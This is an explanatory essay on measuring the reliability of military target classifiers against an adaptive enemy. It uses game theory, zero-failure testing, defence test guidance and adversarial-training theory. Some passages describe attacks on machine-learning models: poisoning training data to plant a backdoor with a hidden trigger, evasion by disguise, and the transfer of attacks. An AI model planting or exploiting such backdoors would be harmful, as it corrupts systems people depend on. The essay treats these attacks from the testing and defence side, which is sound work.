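# The reliability of a military classifier as the outcome of a game against an adaptive enemy

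## Why an error rate changes when an enemy chooses the inputs

A target classifier is a program that sorts what a sensor picks up into targets and non-targets. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2025) traces work on such programs back to the 1970s for synthetic aperture radar alone, a sensor that images the ground by day or night and in nearly any weather. The usual measure of a classifier's reliability is its error rate. Testers run the program on images whose contents they know and count the mistakes.

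That answer assumes that the images in the field will resemble the images in the test. In war, the side that owns the targets has good reason to disguise them, and it may be able to tailor the disguise to the classifier. Some researchers therefore treat the error rate as the outcome of a game between a fielder, who trains, tests and deploys the classifier, and an enemy, who can alter its inputs. Most models of this game come from work on email spam and payment fraud, so applying them to weapons needs its own justification.

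### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A typical classifier gives each sensor return a score that increases with its resemblance to a target, and flags every return whose score reaches a threshold. The miss rate is the share of real targets that the classifier fails to flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-targets that it flags. Radar engineers usually quote the probability of detection, which is one minus the miss rate, together with the probability of false alarm. Both figures are needed to judge a classifier, because one that flags every return has a miss rate of zero but a false-alarm rate of 100%.

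An invented example makes the trade-off exact. Let the scores of non-targets follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let the scores of targets follow the same curve shifted up to mean 2. Two overlapping bell curves are a common picture in this field: *Performance modeling of electro-optical devices for military target acquisition* (2019) uses one curve for noise alone and one for noise plus signal. If the classifier flags every return that scores at or above a threshold t, then

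miss rate = Φ(t − 2)

false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(t)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below z. Suppose the two error rates count equally, so that the fielder wants the lowest average of the two. Raising t slightly adds misses in proportion to the height of the target curve at t, and removes false alarms in proportion to the height of the non-target curve there. The best threshold is where the curves cross, halfway between the means, at t = 1. Both error rates are then 15.9 percent.

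| Threshold t | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.7% | 30.9% | 18.8% |
| 1.0 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 1.5 | 30.9% | 6.7% | 18.8% |
| 2.0 | 50.0% | 2.3% | 26.1% |

Equal weights are a simplification, because an air-defence crew might accept many false alarms to avoid missing one bomber. The weights also don't account for how rare targets are. If one return in a hundred is a target, a threshold of 1 produces about nineteen false alarms for every target detected.

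### The inputs behind the number

The 15.9 percent depends on the two curves as much as on the threshold. If wet weather lowers every target's score by half a point, the miss rate rises to 30.9 percent, even though the program is the same and the threshold is still 1. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) formally treats a fixed detector as a map from a distribution of images to the detection and false-positive rates at each threshold. A measured error rate is one value from that map, so it describes the classifier together with the distribution of inputs that produced it.

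A classifier's error rate can depend heavily on its inputs even when no enemy chooses them. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a modern image network on radar pictures from *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), a public collection that covers 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes. The training pictures came from two plain scenes, sandstone and bare soil. The network's accuracy in identifying the vehicle type was 96.8 percent on held-out pictures from those scenes, but 22.8 percent on pictures from a factory, a city and a wood. The higher figure is slightly inflated because the same held-out pictures helped to decide which version of the network to keep. Both figures are accuracies over 40 types, where guessing would score 2.5 percent, so they do not translate into miss rates.

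Shaya also traced part of the cause to the background, which improved accuracy in scenes like those the network had learned but reduced it in new ones. A network that saw only the background, with the vehicle blanked out, still scored 75.6 percent on the familiar scenes but only 6.9 percent on the new ones. A network that saw only the vehicle scored 30.8 percent on the new scenes, higher than one that saw the whole picture.

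Nobody picked the factory or the wood to defeat the network. But an obvious move for a crew that knew about this weakness would be to park somewhere the training pictures did not cover. The change of scenery would then be a move in a game, though Shaya did not test that case.

### Drift and response

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) pointed out in *Adversarial Classification* that the learning methods then available for "concept drift", meaning data whose pattern changes over time, did not let the change be "a function of the classifier itself". Weather and terrain change regardless of the classifier, but a spammer reads the filter's rejections and rewrites the message in response. The paper is about spam, but its list of similar contests includes aerial surveillance, where the people being watched camouflage their equipment with growing sophistication.

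Later writers call drift exogenous and response endogenous. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) defines exogenous change as coming from outside the deployed model and being largely independent of it, and endogenous change as following from decisions or actions that the model's deployment brings about. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) presents a general theory of endogenous change. The theory covers strategic classification, in which people change their own data to get a better decision from a classifier, as well as cases without hostility, such as a disease forecast that prompts measures against the disease.

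In the worked example, the fielder can respond to rain by collecting new images and moving the threshold to the new crossing point at 0.75, which brings both error rates to 22.7 percent. The rain does not change in response to the threshold, so the error rates stay at 22.7 percent as long as the weather stays the same.

Suppose the weather stays fine, but the enemy can lower any target's score by up to one unit. This limit is the enemy's reach, the largest change in score that the enemy finds worth making. The enemy knows that the threshold is 1, and alters only the 34 percent of targets that score between 1 and 2, because those below 1 are already missed and those at 2 or above would still be detected. Lowering each of these scores to just under 1 raises the miss rate from 15.9 to 50 percent.

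Suppose the fielder mistakes this for drift. Many targets in the new images score just under the old threshold, so the fielder retrains and lowers the threshold to 0.99, below those scores. The miss rate on those images drops to 15.6 percent, but in the field it is 49.6 percent, because the enemy now brings its targets to just under 0.99. The lower figure is correct for the new images, but they show how the enemy responded to the old threshold.

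Real shifts are usually a mixture, as Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, argue. They write the distribution at time t, after someone deploys a model θ, as

D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t) D(θ) + α_t P_t

Here t is time, not the threshold. D(θ) is the part that responds to the model, P_t is the part that changes independently of the model, and α_t is the weight of the second part, between 0 and 1. They then measure a model's expected loss on the distribution that its deployment produces. Their setting is general prediction rather than combat, but the formula also applies to the example. If half of the targets belong to units that have never heard of the classifier and disguise nothing, α is 0.5, and the miss rate is halfway between 15.9 and 50 percent, at about 33 percent.

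Radar engineers test against camouflage. According to Zhou and colleagues, early studies reported the probability of detection separately for camouflaged and uncamouflaged targets, and researchers now use the term "extended operating conditions" for conditions that differ from those in training. Their review lists camouflage among these as an environmental condition, alongside occlusion. This treats camouflage much like rain, as one more setting to vary. A test with standard nets gives the force that fields the classifier little information about nets that the enemy designs after studying it.

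### Choices that depend on each other

When the enemy adapts to the classifier, the best classifier depends on what the enemy does, and the enemy's best disguise depends on the classifier. Game theory describes situations like this. For example, a military might choose between a classifier that uses radar and one that uses heat. The enemy can leave its vehicles undisguised, cover them with radar-scattering nets, or fit them with blankets that hide the engines' heat. The figures below are invented miss rates, in percent, and the false-alarm rate is the same in every case.

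| | No disguise | Nets | Heat blankets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar classifier | 5 | 50 | 10 |
| Heat classifier | 8 | 20 | 40 |

In a test on undisguised vehicles, the radar classifier has an error rate of 5 percent and the heat classifier 8 percent. But the enemy can respond to the fielder's choice. A player's best response is the choice that serves it best given what the other player has chosen, and the enemy's best response to the radar classifier is nets. Against nets, the fielder does better with the heat classifier. The enemy then switches to blankets, the fielder goes back to radar, and the cycle repeats. A pure strategy is a single definite choice, and a Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither side gains by changing its own choice alone. This table has no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies.

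We assume for now that the game is zero-sum, so the enemy's gain from each missed vehicle equals the fielder's loss. The fielder can stop this cycle of switching with a mixed strategy, a choice made at random with fixed probabilities. If it uses the radar classifier with probability p, the expected miss rate is 50p + 20(1 − p) percent against nets and 10p + 40(1 − p) percent against blankets. Both equal 30 percent at p = 1/3. At any other p, one of the disguises would give the enemy a higher miss rate. The enemy can secure the same 30 percent by using nets half the time and blankets half the time. These two mixtures form a Nash equilibrium, and 30 percent is the value of the game, the expected miss rate that each side can guarantee itself. This figure is not in the table, and no test of one classifier against one disguise would produce it.

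So far neither side has seen the other's choice. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits first and a follower sees the commitment before responding. Suppose the fielder can afford only one classifier and the enemy finds out which. The miss rate is then 50 percent with the radar classifier and 40 percent with the heat classifier, so the fielder should buy the heat classifier, even though it came second in the test on undisguised vehicles. If the fielder can instead commit to the one-third lottery, and the enemy learns the odds but not the result of the draw, the miss rate stays at 30 percent. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) explains that in any two-player zero-sum game, committing to the best mixed strategy neither hurts nor helps the leader. This follows from the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann published in 1928.

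The guarantee does not extend to games that are not zero-sum, and many contests of this sort are not. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) makes that point about its own models, which pit a defender against an attacker. One reason is that disguises can have drawbacks for the enemy. Suppose nets slow the convoy so badly that the enemy counts using them as a loss of 45 points of miss rate, while blankets have no drawback. Against the radar classifier, nets are now worth 50 − 45 = 5 to the enemy, and blankets are worth 10. Against the heat classifier, the enemy prefers blankets by a far wider margin. The enemy will therefore use blankets whichever classifier it faces, so the fielder chooses the radar classifier, and the equilibrium miss rate is 10 percent. The rate has fallen from 30 percent to 10 because the enemy cares about the convoy's speed, with no change to the classifiers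 or the disguises. Such a game has no value in the strict sense, though the word can be used loosely for the fielder's error rate at equilibrium.

The appropriate game model depends on facts about the two sides. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, use simultaneous moves when neither side knows what the other has done, and recommend a Stackelberg model when the enemy can learn about the classifier before acting. They consider the zero-sum assumption often too pessimistic, since a fraudster wants profit, which is not the exact opposite of what an email provider wants. They also warn that a game may have several equilibria, and that if each side plays its part of a different one, the result can be arbitrarily bad for either. Their analysis concerns spam and fraud. For a weapon, the relevant facts would include whether the enemy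 has captured a copy and how much a disguise slows its vehicles.

### The number to report

In the worked example, the side fielding the classifier chooses the threshold, and the enemy chooses how far to lower each target's score. The enemy can alter only its own targets, and Dalvi and colleagues restrict their spammer in the same way. The example leaves out decoys, which make harmless objects score like targets and would raise the false-alarm rate rather than the miss rate.

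With the threshold at 1, the classifier misses 15.9 percent of undisguised targets. The miss rate rises to about 33 percent if half of the targets shift their scores by up to one unit to evade detection, and to 50 percent if all of them do. A fielder who expects this response would choose a different threshold and get different error rates. Each figure is correct for the inputs used to calculate it. The dispute is over which one the fielder should report as the classifier's reliability once the enemy can change the scores.

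## The case for estimating reliability from representative tests

A test statistician would define a classifier's reliability as the share of cases it gets right in the conditions where its users will operate it. To estimate that share, testers draw cases from those conditions, count the mistakes and report the result. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Test and Evaluation (T&E)*, guidance updated in January 2026, similarly describes the purpose of testing as providing evidence of how equipment performs under "operationally-representative conditions". On this view, an enemy who disguises vehicles is part of those conditions, like rain or dust, so testers include disguised vehicles in the sample.

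### Fifty-nine trials without a failure

The simplest version is the zero-failure test. Suppose the fielder wants to show that the miss rate is below 5 percent. The tester presents n targets and accepts the classifier only if it flags every one. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of passing is

(1 − p)^n

A classifier that misses 5 percent of targets has a 5.10 percent chance of getting through 58 trials without a miss, and a 4.85 percent chance with 59. A classifier with a higher miss rate has an even smaller chance. So any classifier that misses 5 percent of targets or more will pass a 59-trial test less than one time in twenty, which is what testers mean by "95 percent confidence". The confidence level describes the test procedure, not the probability that a classifier which passed is good, because that probability also depends on how many bad classifiers are tested.

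Stricter limits need many more trials, and so does any allowance for a miss:

| Miss rate to rule out | Trials, no miss allowed | Trials, one miss allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

The second column is included because the zero-failure test often rejects good classifiers. A classifier with a true miss rate of 1 percent passes 59 trials only 55 percent of the time. With 93 trials and one permitted miss, its chance of passing rises to 76 percent, while the fielder keeps the same protection against a bad classifier. Testers can also estimate the miss rate without setting a pass mark. If a classifier misses 64 targets out of 400, the estimate is 16 percent, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 12 to 20 percent.

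These trials measure only misses, so the fielder needs a second test on non-targets. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) shows why with a hypothetical detector of chemical agents. If the contract rewards only a high probability of detection, training will tend to raise the false-alarm rate, possibly until the detector is useless on real missions.

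The arithmetic assumes that the trials are independent draws from the conditions of use, but trials can easily be dependent. Suppose the 59 images show only ten vehicles, and the classifier either flags all the images of a vehicle or misses them all. The tester then has only ten independent trials, and a classifier with a 5 percent miss rate passes 60 percent of the time.

The other part of the assumption, that the draws come from the conditions of use, matters just as much. Extra trials reduce sampling error, but they do not correct for sampling from the wrong conditions. Shaya's network did far worse in new scenes than in familiar ones, and testing it on ten thousand more pictures of sandstone and bare soil would not have revealed this.

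Official rules are meant to protect both parts. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI-enabled systems, calls for an independent test dataset that shares no cases with the training data. Testers keep this dataset from the developers, and it must be "operationally representative". The manual also suggests measuring how closely the test data match the environment where the system will operate.

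### Putting the enemy in the sample

Testers have established ways to represent an enemy. They can use threat replicas, which are copies or imitations of the enemy's equipment, or have friendly troops play the enemy as an opposing force. The enemy also fits naturally into a list of test conditions. For cybersecurity tests, the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2023) lists cyber threats alongside operators, the help desk, training and support documentation as possible parts of an operationally representative environment.

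Once the enemy's behaviour is a condition, the overall miss rate is a weighted average,

M = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + w_k m_k

where m_j is the miss rate under condition j and w_j is the share of encounters in which that condition occurs. Take the invented radar and heat classifiers from the earlier example, and suppose that intelligence reports put 60 percent of enemy vehicles under no disguise, 30 percent under nets and 10 percent under heat blankets. The radar classifier then misses 0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.1 × 10 = 19 percent of vehicles, and the heat classifier misses 14.8 percent. The fielder buys the heat classifier. The leader–follower analysis led to the same purchase, but here nobody had to say what the enemy wants.

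If nets cover only 4 percent of vehicles, the classifier can miss every netted vehicle and still have an overall miss rate below 5 percent. Testers who worry about this can run a separate set of 59 trials for each disguise, which takes more testing but supports a claim about each one.

The tester could also show the opposing force the classifier's output and let the troops improvise instead of acting out a list. The sample would then reflect some of the enemy's ability to react. This is the strongest version of the statistician's position, because it allows for enemy adaptation and still estimates reliability by counting. But 59 trials against one team all depend on that team's ideas, so they support a claim only about that team. A claim about enemies in general would need trials against many teams.

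The approach's main attraction is that the fielder knows how often the procedure will pass a bad classifier, if the sampling assumption holds. The fielder doesn't have to estimate what a missed vehicle is worth to the enemy or how much the enemy dislikes slow convoys. The second of these figures changed the equilibrium in the earlier example.

Field trials also capture effects that laboratory scores leave out. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) notes that technical measures of a system's performance may not correlate directly with its operational performance.

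### Attacks that no test can cover

*AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of the US National Academies' report on testing AI for the Air Force, broadly supports treating the enemy as one of the conditions to test under. It cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which requires testing in realistic operational conditions that include potential adversary action, and concludes that attacks on AI belong among the other threats in those conditions. It describes robustness testing in a similar way, with testers deliberately varying the weather, background, noise or objects in view and checking whether the system still meets its requirements, much as engineers stress-test hardware.

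The committee also acknowledges that the Air Force cannot test for every potential cyber breach of an AI model. In a backdoor attack, for example, an enemy corrupts the training data so that the model behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears, perhaps a particular mark on a vehicle. A sample of ordinary cases will almost never contain the trigger. The committee calls testing against all possible triggers "intractable" because testers do not know what to look for and attackers can hide the trigger from both people and machines.

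The committee proposes changing the purpose of the test. Whoever fields the classifier should restrict access to the data, so that the attack is hard to mount, and should run a monitor to detect falling performance in service. Testers then simulate a backdoor attack and check that the monitor detects it. They can also test against threats that a red team, a group playing the attacker, has already found.

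Disguise, by contrast, requires no access to the computers of the military using the classifier. According to the National Academies, camouflage, concealment and deception remain possible even against strong cyber defences. The National Academies expect ordinary protections to make attacks that need full access to the model impractical, and RAND, an American research organisation, has found that attacks meant to hide objects are hard to carry out. But an attack developed on a more accessible model may transfer to the fielded one, according to the National Academies. They also find that the benchmark datasets used in research are inadequate for simulating attacks in operations, and that defences designed around known attacks do not work against novel ones, so a high score against known attacks is weak evidence of how a classifier will perform against new ones.

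### What official guidance asks for

American and British guidance both require testers to consider hostile action. Neither clearly requires an opponent who reacts to the classifier.

The Department of Defense's manual, which took effect in December 2024, requires testers to include counter-AI techniques (data poisoning, interrogation, evasion and extraction) in live-fire testing, which assesses survivability and lethality. Evasion, defined in the manual as a deliberate attempt to manipulate or deceive an AI system, is the closest of these to disguise. The manual lists these types of attack but does not require whoever plays the attacker to learn from one trial and change methods in the next.

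The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately, because the errors of machine-learning models often follow no predictable statistical distribution and a tiny change in input can change the output sharply. A designed experiment tests selected points and interpolates between them, so it can miss failures between those points. The zero-failure test does not interpolate, so its arithmetic is still valid. But random sampling is a poor way to find rare failures. A failure that affects one input in a thousand has about a 6 percent chance of appearing in 59 trials.

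For the worst case, the guidebook suggests sequential red-teaming and automated searches in which the result of each test determines the next input. Such a search reacts to the classifier, looking for the follower's best response to a model that the fielder has already committed to. However, the existing tools need an accredited simulation to search in, and the method gives up independent trials, which are the statistician's main advantage. Because each trial depends on the one before, the 59-trial calculation does not apply. Finding a failure this way proves that it exists, but does not show how often a real enemy would produce it.

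The guidebook is also advisory. CSIAC (2025), a Defense Department information centre, explains in its slides on the guidebook that instructions and manuals set the department's requirements, while guidebooks help practitioners meet them.

The British Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 Pt 1* (2024) sets the rules for dependable AI in defence. It uses statistical language, requiring developers to demonstrate performance targets "to a level of confidence that is commensurate with the risk associated with failure". They must do so across the whole operational design domain (the conditions they designed the system for), including its boundaries and "realistic edge cases". Security analyses must consider whether an adversary could cause a wrong output with a misleading input.

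The passage most relevant to an adaptive enemy says that risk analyses should include the "reasonably predictable behaviours" of whatever the AI interacts with, in both benign and adversarial environments. This wording could cover an enemy who studies a classifier and disguises its vehicles accordingly, since that behaviour is predictable enough, but it doesn't require analyses to include such an enemy. The ministry also mentions that NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board is developing a certification standard for responsible AI, but does not say how the standard will treat enemies.

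### An enemy who has not yet seen the system

The main objection to a fixed threat list is that testers compile it before the enemy has encountered the classifier, so it describes disguises the enemy developed for other reasons. Once the classifier is in service, the enemy has a new reason to change them.

A better classifier than the one in the worked example might have a threshold 2.33 standard deviations below the average score of targets. It would miss 1 percent of them and have a fair chance of passing the 59-trial test. If the enemy then learned to lower each target's score by one standard deviation, the miss rate would rise to 9.2 percent. The test result would still be valid for the targets in the test, but it would no longer support the claim that the miss rate is below 5 percent.

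The weighted average has the same problem, because the weights may depend on which classifier is fielded. If a military buys the heat classifier because of the 14.8 percent figure, the enemy may soon put a heat blanket on every vehicle, raising the miss rate to 40 percent. Testing can also help the enemy adapt. The National Academies warn that an adversary who sees the training and test data, even without altering them, can use them to find manipulations that defeat a system that passed all its tests.

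A clean test result deserves some suspicion. According to *Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a British government guide, testers who try to make a system misbehave and find no negative evidence have probably not looked hard enough.

Defenders of representative testing reply that threat lists can change too. The Department of Defense's manual requires test plans to identify measures that testers will re-evaluate throughout a system's service, partly because of "the rapidly changing threat environment". Under the manual, the independent test dataset is also expected to grow. According to Whittaker's *AI and Defence*, a law firm's summary of the British Defence AI Centre's handbook, the handbook treats assurance as a cycle rather than a single check. The National Academies also suggest considering "battle reserve" models, presumably ones kept hidden from the enemy until needed.

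How far this answers the objection depends on how quickly the enemy adapts. In the worked example, retraining on the latest disguises barely helped, because the enemy changed them again. Revision works better when the enemy is slow. A crew can adapt in an afternoon if it only has to park somewhere else, but a new camouflage net has to be designed, manufactured and issued to units, which could give testers time to obtain one and repeat the trials.

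The statistician also replies that an equilibrium figure is a worse estimate than one from representative tests, because it depends on the enemy's payoffs, which nobody has measured for a real opponent facing a real target classifier. A threat list may be out of date, but it at least records equipment and tactics that somebody has observed.

This reply is strong against anyone who states an equilibrium miss rate to a decimal place. It is weaker as a defence of the weighted average, because choosing how many test vehicles to put under nets also requires a prediction about the enemy. The miss rates for each separate disguise are easier to defend. Testers can measure them to a stated level of confidence without guessing at the enemy's motives, and the game models need them too. The 30 percent in the radar and heat example, for instance, was calculated from the miss rate of each classifier against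 each disguise.

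## The case for the worst case: zero-sum games

A fielder going to war may have no record of how its enemy weighs a lost vehicle against a slow convoy, and the enemy has good reason to mislead it. Supporters of worst-case analysis therefore agree with the statistician that nobody has measured the enemy's payoffs, and they use a zero-sum game, which doesn't require them. They assume limits on how far the enemy can change what the sensor records, then report the highest error rate that any enemy within those limits could cause. They define a classifier's reliability as the performance the fielder can guarantee under those assumptions.

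### The minimax problem

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, define the error rate of a classifier h under attack in a way that amounts to

L(h) = E[ max ℓ(h(x′), y) ], with the maximum taken over every x′ in N(x)

Here x is the return that the sensor would record without interference, and y is the object's true class, target or non-target. N(x) is the permitted set, which contains every return that the enemy could turn x into. The loss ℓ is 1 if the classifier is wrong and 0 if it is right, so the maximum is 1 whenever at least one permitted change causes an error. E is the average over the objects that the classifier meets. The fielder looks for the classifier with the lowest L(h):

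min over h of E[ max ℓ(h(x′), y) ]

This is the minimax problem. The maximum is inside the average, so the enemy can choose a different change for each object, and it chooses with full knowledge of the classifier. An enemy that knows less, makes mistakes or has a goal other than causing errors can do no more damage, because no permitted change causes a loss above the maximum.

The permitted set replaces a model of the enemy's motives. The fielder assumes that the enemy can make any change inside the set without effort and no change outside it, and so doesn't have to estimate whether the enemy would find a disguise worth the effort. The fielder still needs a representative sample, because the average is taken over objects as they look before any disguise.

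*Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) describes earlier models that let each input vary within a box or an ellipsoid around its recorded value.

### An enemy who deletes features

Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, worked out an early game of this kind in full, with spam filters, dead camera pixels and failed sensors in mind, not weapons. Their enemy can delete up to K features (the separate measurements that a classifier combines) from each object by setting them to zero, and can choose different features for each object. Some limit is necessary because an enemy who could delete every feature would leave nothing to classify.

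The classifier is linear. It multiplies each feature x_j by a weight w_j, adds up the products, and flags the object if the total w·x is positive. Let y be +1 for a target and −1 for a non-target, so that y(w·x) is positive when the classifier is right. Globerson and Roweis train it with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y(w·x)), which is never smaller than the 0-or-1 error. The enemy's best response is to delete the K features with the largest values of y·w_j·x_j, since these contribute most to the right answer. If s is the sum of those K values, the worst-case loss is

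max(0, 1 − y(w·x) + s)

Suppose a classifier looks for a hot engine, tracks and a gun barrel, and records each as 1 or 0. It multiplies each value by a weight, adds the results and subtracts 3, a constant the enemy cannot alter. A tank that shows all three features scores 6 − 3 = 3 whether the weights are 4, 1 and 1 or 2, 2 and 2, and the loss is zero in both cases. If the enemy can hide one feature, it hides the engine from the classifier with unequal weights, which lowers the score to −1, and the classifier misses the tank. With equal weights, the score is 1 whichever feature the enemy hides, and the classifier still flags the tank. Training against such an enemy therefore discourages reliance on any single feature.

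The fielder minimises the sum of the worst-case losses over the training examples, plus a penalty on large weights. A maximisation nested inside a minimisation is often hard to solve, but here the enemy's choice is a linear problem. Globerson and Roweis could therefore replace the inner maximum with an equivalent minimum and merge the two steps into one quadratic program, which standard software can solve. They also considered an enemy who must delete the same features from every object, which might better model an army that issues one kind of net to all its vehicles. They found no efficient way to solve this version unless the possible deletions were few enough to list.

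In their tests, the method learned to tell pairs of handwritten digits apart from 50 examples of each. As they removed up to 150 of the 784 pixels from the test images, its error rate rose more slowly than that of a standard support vector machine, a linear classifier trained without accounting for an enemy. But they removed the pixels at random, so the test did not include the enemy that the method was designed for. They also tuned K on separate images with the same number of missing pixels, and a military fielding a classifier would not have such examples of the enemy's disguises before a war. On one of their two spam collections, the method lost its advantage once they deleted more than 20 of the 185 words the filter used, and both filters then did no better than assigning every message to the more common class.

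### Adversarial training as a game

No short formula gives the enemy's best response to a modern image network, so engineers use adversarial training instead. For each training image, a program searches for the permitted change that raises the loss most, then adjusts the network to lower the loss on the changed image. It repeats this many times.

Gao, Liu and Yu (2022), in *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game*, describe adversarial deep learning as a zero-sum leader–follower game. The leader chooses the network's parameters. The follower sees them and chooses an attack, a rule that assigns each image a change no larger than a radius ε. The leader tries to minimize the expected loss, and the follower tries to maximize it. Gao and colleagues prove that this game has a Stackelberg equilibrium and that the equilibrium network solves the adversarial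 training problem.

The theorem assumes a fixed network structure, with a given number and width of layers. Each parameter must lie between fixed bounds, the loss must vary continuously with the network's output, and the attack radius must be fixed in advance. Without bounds on the parameters, a fielder might keep improving the network by making them larger and never reach a best one.

Their choice of a leader–follower game matters too, because with networks of a fixed structure, the game may have no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies. For a finite set of images, Gao and colleagues show that the equilibrium loss is highest, or tied for highest, when the fielder commits to a classifier first. It can be lower when both sides choose simultaneously and may randomise, and lower still when the enemy commits first. In the earlier example with radar and heat classifiers, the losses are 40, 30 and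 20 percent respectively. An enemy forced to commit first would choose nets, and the fielder would respond with the heat classifier. The guarantee for a single classifier that the enemy can inspect is therefore 40 percent, the most cautious of the three figures.

A proof that a best network exists doesn't mean that training will find it. The theorem also concerns the loss, not the error rate. Gao and colleagues claim that, with a loss based on the margin between the right class and its closest rival, the equilibrium network has the highest accuracy under attack of any network with its structure. Their proof doesn't seem to establish this. With that loss, a negative value means a correct answer. Suppose one network has worst-case losses of −1 and 0.5 on two images, and another has −0.1 on both. The first has the lower average loss but gets one image wrong, while the second gets both right.

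Programs cannot easily minimise the error rate directly, because it jumps between values, so they minimise a smoother substitute. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) treats this mismatch as a fundamental flaw in the usual method, and proves that guarantees about the error rate hold only if the defender and the attacker optimise different objectives. The calculation that solves the zero-sum contest over errors is therefore not itself zero-sum.

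Training a network to resist attack can considerably reduce its accuracy on unaltered images. Gao and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, against changes of up to 8/255, or about 3 percent, of each pixel's range. It classified 72.2 percent of unaltered images correctly but only 40.1 percent under attack. A little further training raised the accuracy on unaltered images to 75.4 percent and left the accuracy under attack almost unchanged, so part of the loss was avoidable. Accuracy under attack is usually measured with a particular attack program, and a stronger attack might cause more errors, as Bhagoji and colleagues point out about their own experiments.

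### Errors that no classifier can avoid

Bhagoji and colleagues work out how much of such an error rate is due to the network by determining when the enemy can make a target and a non-target look identical. If the sets of returns the enemy is permitted to produce from each overlap, the enemy can give both the same return, and any classifier will get at least one of them wrong.

Take ten targets and ten non-targets, and suppose that the enemy can make six separate pairs of this kind. Every classifier then makes at least six errors on the twenty objects, an average error of 30 percent. The best bound comes from finding as many pairs as possible. This is a problem in optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. Here a pair costs 0 if the enemy can make its members identical and 1 if it cannot. With equal numbers of targets and non-targets, Bhagoji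 and colleagues prove that

lowest possible error = (1 − C) / 2

where C is the lowest average cost of pairing the two groups. In the example C is 0.4, which gives 30 percent again. The result is exact if the fielder may use any classifier at all, and it is a lower bound if the fielder must choose from a narrower range.

The worked example with two bell curves shows how quickly the bound can rise. Earlier, the enemy could only lower the scores of its own targets. If it can instead move any object's score by up to 1 in either direction, it can lower every target's score by 1 and raise every non-target's score by 1. Both groups then have mean 1 and the same spread, so the scores carry no information about which objects are targets.

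The same result follows from the error rates. With a threshold t, the enemy can hide every target that scores below t + 1 and trigger a false alarm from every non-target that scores at least t − 1. The miss rate is Φ(t − 1) and the false-alarm rate is 1 − Φ(t − 1). They add up to 1, so the average error is 50 percent at every threshold, the same as for a program that flags everything. The only way to do better would be to look in the raw image for information that the score leaves out.

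For smaller shifts, Bhagoji and colleagues' theorem on normally distributed data gives the exact minimum average error. If the enemy can move any score by up to β, with β no greater than 1, this minimum is Φ(β − 1), and the fielder achieves it by setting the threshold at 1.

| Largest shift β | Non-target mean after attack | Target mean after attack | Lowest average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 15.9% |
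| 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 22.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 30.9% |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 40.1% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50.0% |

Bhagoji and colleagues also calculated the bound for real images, using 2,000 from each of two classes in three public collections. Adversarially trained networks had error rates above the bound, and the excess grew with the size of the changes allowed. It was largest for CIFAR-10. The enemy needed much larger changes there than in the other collections to reduce the best possible classifier to guessing, but training stopped working at changes far smaller than that. Much of the error on those photographs therefore came from the training method, not the images. However, a bound based on a sample tends to be too low, because the best classifier for 4,000 particular images can exploit gaps between them that further images would fill.

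*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) also uses optimal transport to derive bounds on error under attack that depend on the shape of the data, not on any particular classifier. Earlier work derived a classifier's vulnerability from its errors on unaltered inputs. Under the newer bounds, even a classifier with a perfect test score can have an unavoidable error rate when attacked.

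More recent work extends the theory in ways a tester would need. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) covers more than two classes and other ways of scoring mistakes. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) proves a central limit theorem for the worst-case loss calculated from a sample, which describes how much that loss varies between samples. It also bounds the gap between a trained classifier's performance on the sample and its performance on new data. These results make it easier to analyse the worst case with statistical methods, but only once somebody has chosen the permitted set.

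*Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) identifies a critical attack radius that depends on the number of training examples. Below that radius, most of the error in its bounds comes from limited data. Above it, most comes from the enemy's changes, so collecting more images of the same kind helps little.

### The charge of pessimism

Brückner and Scheffer object that minimax play often rests on "overly pessimistic assumptions about the adversary's behavior" and may give the learner a worse result than it could have had. The convoy example supports their objection. A fielder who plans for the worst case chooses the heat classifier because it misses at most 40 percent of vehicles. If the enemy avoids nets because of the delay, the heat classifier misses 40 percent, which is within the guarantee, but the radar classifier would have missed only 10 percent.

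Planning for the worst case can also give the fielder no basis for choosing a threshold. When the enemy can shift every score by 1, all thresholds have the same worst-case average error. But if the enemy does nothing, the average error is 15.9 percent at a threshold of 1 and 42.1 percent at a threshold of 3.

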